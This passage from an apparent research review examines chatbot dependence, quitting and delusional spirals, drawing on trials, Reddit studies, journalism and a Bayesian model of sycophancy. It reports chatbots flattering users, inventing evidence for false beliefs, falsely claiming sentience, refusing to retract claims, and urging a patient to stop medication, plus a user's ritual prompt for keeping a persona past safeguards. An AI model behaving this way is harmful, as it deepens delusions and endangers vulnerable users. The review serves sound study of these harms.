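An earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab gave people more freedom over how much they used a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Average use per person ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day.

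In a month-long randomised trial, people who spent more time using ChatGPT were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end than people who used it less, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have been seasonal.

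The trial found little sign that dependence only increases. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point in that week's score was associated with only 0.76 extra points at the end of the month, so people who began with high scores tended to come down. Fang and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high scores fall because they were partly due to chance. Too few participants were highly dependent for the trial to show whether severe dependence persists.

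People's preferences changed more clearly. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports whether participants in the same trial said they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topics | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Fell by 10.3% | Rose by 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Fell by 5.4% | Rose by 9.5% |
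| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Personal conversations therefore moved preferences towards AI the most. Yet Fang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for time spent, people assigned to personal conversations scored lower on emotional dependence than people assigned to open-ended ones. A questionnaire about distress and need could miss a user who feels fine but has begun to take their problems to ChatGPT before turning to friends.

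Later experiments tested whether AI support changes people's preferences only if they want it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose AI next time, even if they had asked for a person.

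The change in willingness may reflect what people learned rather than a change in what they fundamentally want. Someone who expected a chatbot to be useless and found it kind could change their mind again after a better conversation with a friend. The experiments measured willingness immediately after five minutes of chatbot use, so they don't show how long the change lasts.

If use increases preference and preference increases use, the process reinforces itself, but use doesn't necessarily keep growing. For example, if one extra conversation this week causes half an extra conversation next week, a quarter the week after, and so on, the total effect is two conversations, and use returns to its original level. If each extra conversation instead caused 1.2 the following week, use would keep growing until the person ran out of time or interest.

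None of these trials measured that number, because they all told participants how often to talk to the chatbot. A trial could measure it by giving a random half of users a reason to have extra conversations for one week, then counting how many conversations both groups chose to have in the following months.

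## Stopping use: breaks, failed attempts to quit and withdrawn models

The most direct way to test whether someone is stuck with an AI system is to take it away for a while. If their earlier preferences return, or if they decide after the break that they would rather use AI less, the state was not absorbing. If they go back to using it as before, the result is ambiguous, because both a contented user and Frankfurt's willing addict would do the same.

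An imposed break also measures only part of the exit rate, which depends on how often people try to stop and how often they succeed. Paying people to stop makes nearly all of them try, so a paid break shows how they get on without the product but not how often they would have left on their own.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

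The table compares the two-week group with the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | When measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | During the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Social support | During the two weeks | +0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | During the two weeks | +0.18 |
| Loneliness | Two weeks after the break | −0.16 |
| Self-reported time using AI | Two weeks after the break | −0.43 |
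| Logged time on ChatGPT | Two weeks after the break | −0.11 (not significant) |

Some people asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI, although 42% of comments from the two-week group described little or no change in their social lives. The break had no significant effect on mood, general well-being or hours worked. Zhao and colleagues' comparison, which Fang and colleagues' month-long trial lacked, suggests that ordinary use was making people slightly lonelier and that the effect was reversible. Loneliness fell more among people with older accounts, so extended use had not made it permanent.

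It is less clear whether the break changed how much people wanted to use AI. Two weeks later, the two-week group reported using it much less than the one-day group did. However, among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly. Those in the two-week group averaged about five fewer minutes a day on ChatGPT than before the experiment. People who have just completed a long break may think of themselves as lighter users than they are. Some may also have cut back on other AI services, which the records did not cover.

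By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had left the study, compared with 14% of the two-week group, probably because participants earned $80 for completing the two-week break and only $5.71 for the one-day break. Adjusting for this difference in dropout gave similar estimates, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers.

The trial also probably included few people who were stuck, because it excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week. Even if 2% of ChatGPT users could not leave and all of them had been eligible, a group of 306 would have included only about six, too few to affect the averages.

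Zhao and colleagues' main results do not include how much participants would have wanted to be paid for a second break. This would have been useful because a lower price would mean that people valued AI less after living without it.

### Earlier breaks from social media

Economists have measured this change for Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid people to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Afterwards, these people used Facebook less and valued it less than a control group did. On average, their preference for Facebook could still change, even after years of use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report in *Digital addiction* (2026) that the break also raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

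Their own experiment, first published in 2022, tested separately for habit and for problems with self-control in about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. For three weeks, the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of social media, browsers and YouTube. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group. About a fifth of the reduction had lasted, which is evidence of habit, since using less for a while made it easier to use less later.

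Other participants could set daily time limits on their own apps. Nobody paid them to, but 89% set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. Willingness to pay for limits on one's own use is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction. Setting a limit shows a second-order preference in behaviour, which is better evidence than a survey answer. However, the researchers guided participants through setting the limits, and far fewer would probably have done so unprompted.

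Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how people plan, and the participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook advertisements. In the original paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so asking them would have given too low an estimate.

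An AI company could offer the same feature and treat uptake as a sign that a user wants to cut back. But declining it would be ambiguous, because neither a contented user nor one who no longer wants to leave would see a reason to set a limit.

### Staying because everyone else does

People may also keep using a product they dislike because everyone around them uses it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) measured this for TikTok and Instagram in an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks. To encourage honesty, they told students they might later receive a real offer based on their answers. They then asked about other students deactivating as well.

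| Who deactivates for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student, and some of the other participants | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The top row shows Zablocki's exit cost, at least for a temporary exit. The bottom row shows that this cost can disappear when everyone leaves together. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's presence on campus. Among those who kept using a platform they wished were gone, 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. The original version of the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the platforms make students worse off overall, although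 the usual measure of consumer benefit suggests the opposite.

These answers may partly reflect concern for other people. A student who enjoys TikTok might still pay to remove it because they think it harms their friends. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with the 60% implied by their payments. For Instagram, the direct question produced a figure of 57%, which was higher than the share implied by payments.

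The experiment shows why continued use is poor evidence of what a person wants. These students had a low exit rate as individuals, yet many would gladly have left as a group. Companion chatbots should be less likely to trap users this way, because they work just as well if none of the user's friends have one. The risk is greater for AI used at work or school, where someone might fear falling behind colleagues or classmates who keep using it. Asking these users whether they would stop if everyone around them did would help distinguish this pressure from their own preference.

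### People trying to quit chatbots

Researchers have studied attempts to quit chatbots mainly through posts on Reddit. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 entries by people who described their chatbot use as addictive. The largest group was 125 entries by people absorbed in role play with fictional characters. Another 86 were by people attached to a chatbot as a companion, and 13 were by people who felt compelled to keep asking it questions.

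Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 45 described relapse, defined as being unable to cut down voluntarily. Some people repeatedly deleted and reinstalled an app. Simply trying to break the habit helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Finding a substitute, such as writing stories or taking up a hobby, helped in 18 of the 19 cases where role-players tried it. Making real connections helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players. These numbers are very small, and people may be more likely to write about a hobby that worked than one that didn't, but they suggest that what helps depends on what the chatbot was providing.

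Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, examined 318 posts by people aged 13 to 17 who used Character.AI, a site for talking to fictional characters. Their coding of the posts gives a rough idea of what happened when users tried to stop using the site.

| What the post described | Number of posts |
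|---|---|
| Returning after quitting | 15 |
| Trying similar sites | 6 |
| Using it less after making friends, starting a relationship or finding other priorities | 18 |
| Leaving because the site had become too restrictive | 17 |

In 40 posts, teenagers described realising that the site was harming them. New relationships also made users less attached to the site, much as close outside ties made people in Wright's study less attached to the religious movements they left. Users who left the site because of stricter filters may still have wanted the same things, and some looked for the old experience elsewhere.

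An exit or relapse rate calculated from this table would be misleading, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "quit", and nobody knows how many other teenagers left without writing about it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) reports 153 posts from two forums about AI harms that were mainly about relapse, recovery or support. This count reflects what people discuss on such forums. People who recover may stop visiting them, which would produce a version of the clinician's illusion.

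Nearly all these people wanted to cut down or stop. They resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, so we can learn little from their struggles about people who are happy to continue and have no reason to ask strangers for help. A few were less certain, including a teenager who asked whether spending so much time on the site was really bad if it brought them joy.

A company can also make leaving harder. When users try to delete a Character.AI account, a message warns them that they will lose "the love that we shared", along with their chats and memories. This adds a penalty for leaving, in the sense used earlier for religious movements. Comparing how many people abandon the deletion after seeing this message with how many do so after a neutral one would show how much difference the wording makes.

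### Whether chatbot addiction is a disorder

Some researchers doubt that people like these are addicted. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) notes that researchers have created at least four questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorder. It argues that calling use an addiction requires convincing evidence of impaired control and harm, not just heavy or habitual use. Without that evidence, researchers could treat an everyday habit as an illness.

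Shen and colleagues reply that their Reddit entries contain such evidence. In 63 of the 197 entries with symptoms, chatbot use conflicted with other parts of life, such as schoolwork. These entries show that some users believe a chatbot has seriously disrupted their lives, but not how common that is or whether the chatbot was the main cause. In 22 role-play entries, people linked their chatbot use to excessive daydreaming, which for some had been a problem long before they used chatbots.

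In a recent review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues found that the field lacks a common framework and that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis. Vasiliu's 2026 review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, also does not treat it as an established disorder.

Detecting an absorbing state depends on whether people leave it, not on the outcome of this dispute. Almost everyone eventually leaves cocaine dependence, which is a recognised disorder, while a person could be permanently committed to a chatbot without meeting the criteria for any disorder. The little evidence available suggests that many people do leave. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* reports a six-month exercise programme for 30 students whose scores put them at risk. By the end, 25 had returned to normal levels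 of use. There was no control group, and the researchers had chosen students with high scores, which tend to fall on a second measurement anyway, so the exercise may have done little. The result still counts against the idea that a high score usually marks a state that people cannot leave.

### Altered and withdrawn companions

Companies sometimes change or remove a chatbot for everyone at once, including people who would never have volunteered for a break. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users found it colder than GPT-4o, the model it replaced.

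*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before each change with the 30 days after. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT, and many users wrote as if their companion had gone or become someone else. Among posts expressing this loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

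The rise could come partly from different people posting. Suppose a forum normally has 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative. If 40 people who rarely post each post one complaint, 53 of 140 posts are negative, or 38%, even though the regulars feel no worse. Following the same users before and after the change would avoid this problem.

The distress seems real. An earlier paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. But distress is weak evidence that someone is trapped. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* argues that it may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support. Like the sadness people reported at the end of Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial,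 the distress shows that users valued what they had, and it may fade.

What people do after losing a companion chatbot is more informative. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, studied online communities of companion users and found that reactions depended partly on whether people saw the loss as final. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, users who thought they could reverse the loss sometimes became stuck trying to rebuild the old personality from saved chats. Frankfurt's willing addict would do the same. If this pattern is common, a clear, permanent ending might help more people move on than an update they hope to undo.

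Reddit posts cannot show how many users returned to the altered product, moved to another one or stopped altogether, because people in any of these groups may stop posting. Account records would help if researchers also asked users about competing services. Even with those records, an update would be a poor test of the effects of removing a chatbot, because the chatbot is still available and people who leave may still want the old version.

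An age limit might provide a better test. Namvarpour and colleagues note that Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. Researchers could compare users who were just under 18 at the time with those just over, since the two groups should otherwise be very similar. They could count how many of the younger group came back when they turned 18, and ask the rest whether they had found another chatbot or no longer wanted one. Some teenagers will have lied about their age to keep access, and it would be useful to know how many.

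## Delusional spirals with chatbots and how people left them

In a delusional spiral, a person grows more confident in a false belief over a long exchange with a chatbot that reinforces it. This changes their beliefs more than their values, since someone who comes to think they have broken modern encryption may still care about the same things as before. But people in a spiral often lose insight into their own state, and this comes closest to being unable to want to leave. Unlike most smokers, who know they have a habit to give up, someone who thinks a chatbot is a conscious being held captive believes they have a friend to rescue and doesn't see that they are deluded.

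People do recover from delusions, so a delusion need not be an absorbing state, even though psychiatric manuals define it as a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. That definition describes how the belief responds to evidence at the time. "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusional spirals with chatbots, is not a recognised diagnosis. Most reported cases involve delusions without other psychotic symptoms such as hallucinations, and they typically begin with everyday chatbot use, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026).

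### A Bayesian model of spiralling

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether only careless thinkers are at risk. The simulated user is Bayesian, meaning she updates her confidence exactly as probability theory requires, given what she assumes about the chatbot. She is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe.

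In each round, she states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and tells her about one. With probability π, its reply is sycophantic, and it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just gave, making it up if necessary. Otherwise the reply is impartial, and the chatbot picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully.

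Each real piece of evidence points to the truth 60% of the time, so a user who trusts the chatbot multiplies the odds of a belief by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 when a reply supports it and divides them by 1.5 when a reply contradicts it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π, with users starting at 50% confidence. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

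Very few users spiralled with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more did when even a tenth of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of users spiralled, and the other half became confident of the truth only because they happened to lean that way early on.

Chandra and colleagues did not report how likely a user is to recover from a false belief, but we can calculate this from their parameters. Each net confirmation multiplies the odds she gives the false opinion by 1.5, so going from 50% to 99% confidence takes 12 of them (1.5¹² is about 130, and the odds need to reach 99 to 1). She then states the false opinion more than 99% of the time, and a sycophantic chatbot nearly always confirms it again. If the chatbot always validates her, her chance of ever returning to even odds is about 1 in 10¹⁴, which is the sum of 1.5^(−k(k+1)/2) over all k from 12 upwards,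 divided by the same sum from k = 0. The same method gives the chances for other chatbots.

| Chatbot's behaviour once the user is 99% sure of a falsehood | Chance that she ever returns to even odds |
|---|---|
| Always validates, with invented evidence if needed | About 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| Validates half the time and is otherwise impartial | About 1 in 2,500 |
| Always validates, but only with true evidence | About 1 in 170 |
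| Impartial | Certain, after 60 rounds on average |

In the last row, impartial replies favour the truth by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 confirmations a round, so undoing 12 confirmations takes 60 rounds on average. The user reasons the same way in every row, so whether she is trapped depends on the system's policy, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

For a user who is already certain of a falsehood, the tipping point is π = 1/6, or about 17%. Above it, each reply makes her more certain on average, and below it she drifts back towards the truth. Chandra and colleagues cite the SycEval benchmark for a rough estimate that π is between 50% and 70% in leading models. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a narrower measure from the same benchmark, in which models abandoned a correct answer to agree with a user's incorrect one 14.66% of the time. These figures fall on opposite sides of the tipping point, and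 neither measures π in a long personal conversation, so we can't tell from them which side real chatbots are on.

Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first was a chatbot that never invents evidence but still chooses what to mention. It reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. At least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports a false belief 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so the chatbot can mislead just by choosing which piece to mention.

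The second remedy was to tell users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, which reduced spirals much more. These informed users estimate π, the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, from its replies. They soon recognize that a chatbot that always agrees is sycophantic, but are more vulnerable to one that is sycophantic 10% to 50% of the time, because they still give its replies some weight. Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals either. Informed users were more vulnerable to a factual chatbot than to one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than fabrications.

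Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This limit holds only if the chatbot is their sole source of information, as it is for the simulated user, who has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult. A single negative opinion from outside could cancel all 12 confirmations if she thought such an opinion was 130 times more likely when her belief was false than when it was true.

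### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group run by the Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or dismissing counterevidence, and used a language model to apply them to every message.

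Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

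Moore and colleagues point out that these topics could be either a cause or a result of heavy use. The study had no comparison group of heavy users without delusions, who might also flirt with a chatbot or discuss whether it is conscious. The users averaged about 250 conversations each, so the end of one conversation can't be counted as leaving the spiral.

The coding was only moderately reliable. On a test sample of 560 messages, the language model's agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.566, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human raters' agreement with one another was 0.613. For the code that marked chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, the model's agreement with people was 0.08. That code predicted longer conversations, but the finding means little when agreement is so poor.

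*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to study how users and chatbots influence each other over time. In its model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades at a constant rate. A delusional message adds βe^(−λn) to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of a delusional message n turns later, where β is the initial strength of the effect and λ is the rate of fading. The paper estimated β and λ for four kinds of influence. The last column of the table shows the average influence built up from all earlier messages.

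| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average built-up influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot at first, but the effect fades so fast that after about two turns the chatbot affects the user more. The largest cumulative influence is the chatbot's on itself, with its earlier messages on average roughly tripling the odds that its next one will be delusional. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to start delusional episodes and chatbots keep them going, partly by staying consistent with what they have already written.

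In this model, the effect of any single message fades. After ten turns, about 6% of a chatbot message's influence on later chatbot messages remains. Spirals last because new delusional messages arrive before the effects of old ones have faded. But the model describes what people write, and someone may stop writing about a belief and still hold it.

The model fit much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user, which is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo delusions users would have developed anyway. It is not proof, because something outside the conversation, such as several nights without sleep, could affect both sides' messages. Mehta and colleagues considered it unethical to run an experiment that might induce delusions. They also did not model what happens when a chatbot corrects the user, so their results can't show whether correction helps.

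If a chatbot's earlier messages sustain a spiral, starting a new conversation should weaken it, at least when the chatbot has no memory of previous ones. Some users worked against this. One user described by Moore and colleagues asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into several conversations. Like Frankfurt's willing addict, this user restored the state when it might otherwise have lapsed.

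*DelusionEval* (2026) had current chatbots continue conversations from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still showed behaviours characteristic of spirals.

### What users and their families report

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project's website. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and other people who knew a user wrote the remaining 90. Pairs of clinically experienced raters coded each account and found clear descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102. The table shows how often accounts of each kind mentioned certain features.

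| Feature | Users' own accounts (95) | Other people's accounts (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Delusional beliefs | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Recovery | 8 accounts | 0 accounts |
| Ongoing symptoms | 6 accounts | 24 accounts |

Loss of insight was 37.9 percentage points more common in other people's accounts than in users' own. One reason is that users who report harm to a support group must already suspect that something went wrong, so those with no insight appear only if someone else writes about them.

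The gap does not measure how much users underestimate their problems, because the two sets of accounts mostly concern different people. Morrin and colleagues suggest that relatives may report more severe or conspicuous cases. The two groups also answered different questions. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated. The study of cocaine users and their informants was better suited to measuring underestimation because it compared two reports about each patient. Nobody seems to have done this for people in delusional spirals.

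Overall, eight accounts mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned ongoing symptoms, but these figures are not exit rates. At least 147 accounts mentioned neither outcome, and some of those people may have recovered. Each account describes one moment, which could be a week or a year after the spiral began. People who recover quickly may never contact a support group, while families of people who stay deluded have good reason to, which could produce the clinician's illusion. The raters also often disagreed about whether an account described recovery (their agreement score was 0.35).

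Among the 84 accounts that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months. If all 185 people had been ill for four months, eight recoveries in 740 person-months would give an exit rate of about 1% a month. Counting only the 38 people with a stated outcome raises the rate to about 5%. Neither estimate is credible, because the durations include spirals that had not yet ended.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychotic symptoms. Of these, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The search could find only patients whose clinicians had recorded their chatbot use, and the researchers did not track who recovered.

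OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people in late 2025, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure would be the same whether the same 560,000 people were stuck all year or a different 560,000 were affected each week and recovered by the next. To estimate an exit rate, researchers would have to follow people from soon after a spiral began, and ideally also interview someone close to them.

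### How people got out

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people from an online community for those who had experienced spirals. Most had begun with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role play or intense collaboration on big theories. The researchers' conference poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, lists rejecting family members' concerns as a theme. It calls the moment someone leaves a spiral "the break", and quotes one person who concluded, "I was just wrong". The fullest accounts of what led to such breaks come from journalists.

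Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025 and came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He doubted it at first because he had not finished high school, but ChatGPT told him this gave him a unique perspective.

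Brooks contacted government authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them, and began to doubt his claims when nobody replied. He then took the claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible. ChatGPT did not admit that none of it was real until he confronted it. Gemini had not been part of the original conversation, so it had no earlier claims to stay consistent with. But consulting a second chatbot does not reliably help, since other members of his support group had unsettling experiences with Gemini.

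A man called James had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, and was still trying to do so when he read about Brooks in The New York Times. He recognised his own experience within a few paragraphs. He sent the article to friends, who replied with sympathy. They had not known how deeply involved he was, so their support came only after he had begun to leave the spiral.

Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, spent six months absorbed in a project to teach language models empathy. At its peak, he talked to ChatGPT from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m. Dupré reports in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that Nicholls then saw Brooks on CNN and was struck that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both of them.

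Chandra and colleagues' model suggests why these stories could be so effective. Within one conversation, praise for a brilliant idea looks much like flattery. Brooks and Eugene Torres, another well-known case, both kept spiralling after they began to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic. Seeing the same praise given to a stranger with a different idea is much stronger evidence of flattery, and it lowers a person's trust in the chatbot without requiring them to refute the theory.

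Asking the chatbot whether its claims are true is less likely to help. A writer named Small spent more than ten hours a day with ChatGPT, which told her about her past lives and a soulmate. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that she repeatedly asked whether its claims were real, and it never retracted them. CBS News describes her waiting at a beach one evening while the chatbot assured her that the soulmate was coming. She could check that claim, unlike the story about past lives.

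Others suffered the consequences of the spiral before they encountered any argument against it. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) describes a man who began to pull away from his chatbot one night while he was stranded and sleeping rough. A family member helped him get home. In most of these stories, people left after something happened outside the conversation, just as Wright found that people left religious movements after breaks in their isolation.

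These accounts show that a delusional spiral can end, even after months of near-constant use, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens, because they come almost entirely from people who got out. Brooks told Dupré that for every email from someone like Nicholls, he gets one from a person who insists they were never deluded. If so, the publicity that helps some people get out doesn't persuade others, many of whom probably never write to him.

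The support group's moderators have had the most success with people who had already begun to doubt. Some members relapsed and came back within days, so a person who leaves a spiral once may not have left for good. The moderators find scientific delusions easier to break than spiritual ones, because a mathematical claim can sometimes be proved wrong. Dex, one of the group's founders, lost his marriage after his wife came to believe she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He has given up hope of reconnecting with her, and her story reached journalists only because he told it.

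Some people keep the belief after they stop using the chatbot, much as many former members of the Unification Church stayed loyal to its beliefs. Brooks describes people who are "so deep in it that they don't need ChatGPT anymore" and who see their delusion in everything. Conversely, one of Yang and colleagues' interviewees refused to stop using chatbots because they were so useful for work.

Doctors' case reports describe people leaving these spirals through treatment. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman whose delusions resolved after she went into hospital and took antipsychotic medication. Three months later she became psychotic again. She had stopped the medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued her immersive chatbot use, any of which could have contributed to the relapse.

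*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose chatbot, which he called Noah, encouraged him to skip his antipsychotic medication. His doctors pointed to concrete harms rather than arguing about whether Noah was right. They switched him to long-acting injections and agreed a plan with him to limit his chatbot use and join an in-person support group. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he became disappointed with the chatbot for misleading him. Because several things changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much of this was due to using the chatbot less.

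Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask patients how breaks from the chatbot affect them. If a belief weakens during a break and returns when use resumes, the conversations are probably helping to sustain it. If the belief persists through months without the chatbot, taking the chatbot away is unlikely to be enough to end it.

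## Classifiers for distorted values and beliefs in Claude conversations

Support groups and hospitals usually learn of a delusional spiral only after someone has noticed a problem. The company that runs a chatbot can search everyone's conversations, including those of users with no complaints. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check the results because the conversations are private, but the team published its prompts so that other companies could run the same test.

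### Distortion potential and amplifying factors

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mainly measures the potential for these outcomes. A doctor has this potential too, because the doctor controls prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their health. The potential does no harm if the doctor acts in what the patient considers to be their own best interests.

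Reality distortion potential is the risk that a conversation will give the user false beliefs, for example if Claude agrees that a neighbour is spying on them. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let Claude make moral judgements for them, such as whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential arises when they let Claude make decisions that depend on their values, such as when they send a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

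The study also looks for four amplifying factors, which might make distortions more likely but are not distortions themselves. Authority projection means treating the AI as a superior, in extreme cases by calling it "Master". Attachment is a strong emotional bond with it. Reliance and dependency means needing it to get through the day. Vulnerability covers circumstances such as a bereavement or a mental health crisis.

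Each of the seven measures has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. For value judgements, a user gets a mild rating for occasionally asking Claude's opinion, a moderate rating for regularly asking it to settle what is right and wrong, and a severe rating for trusting no ethical guidance but Claude's.

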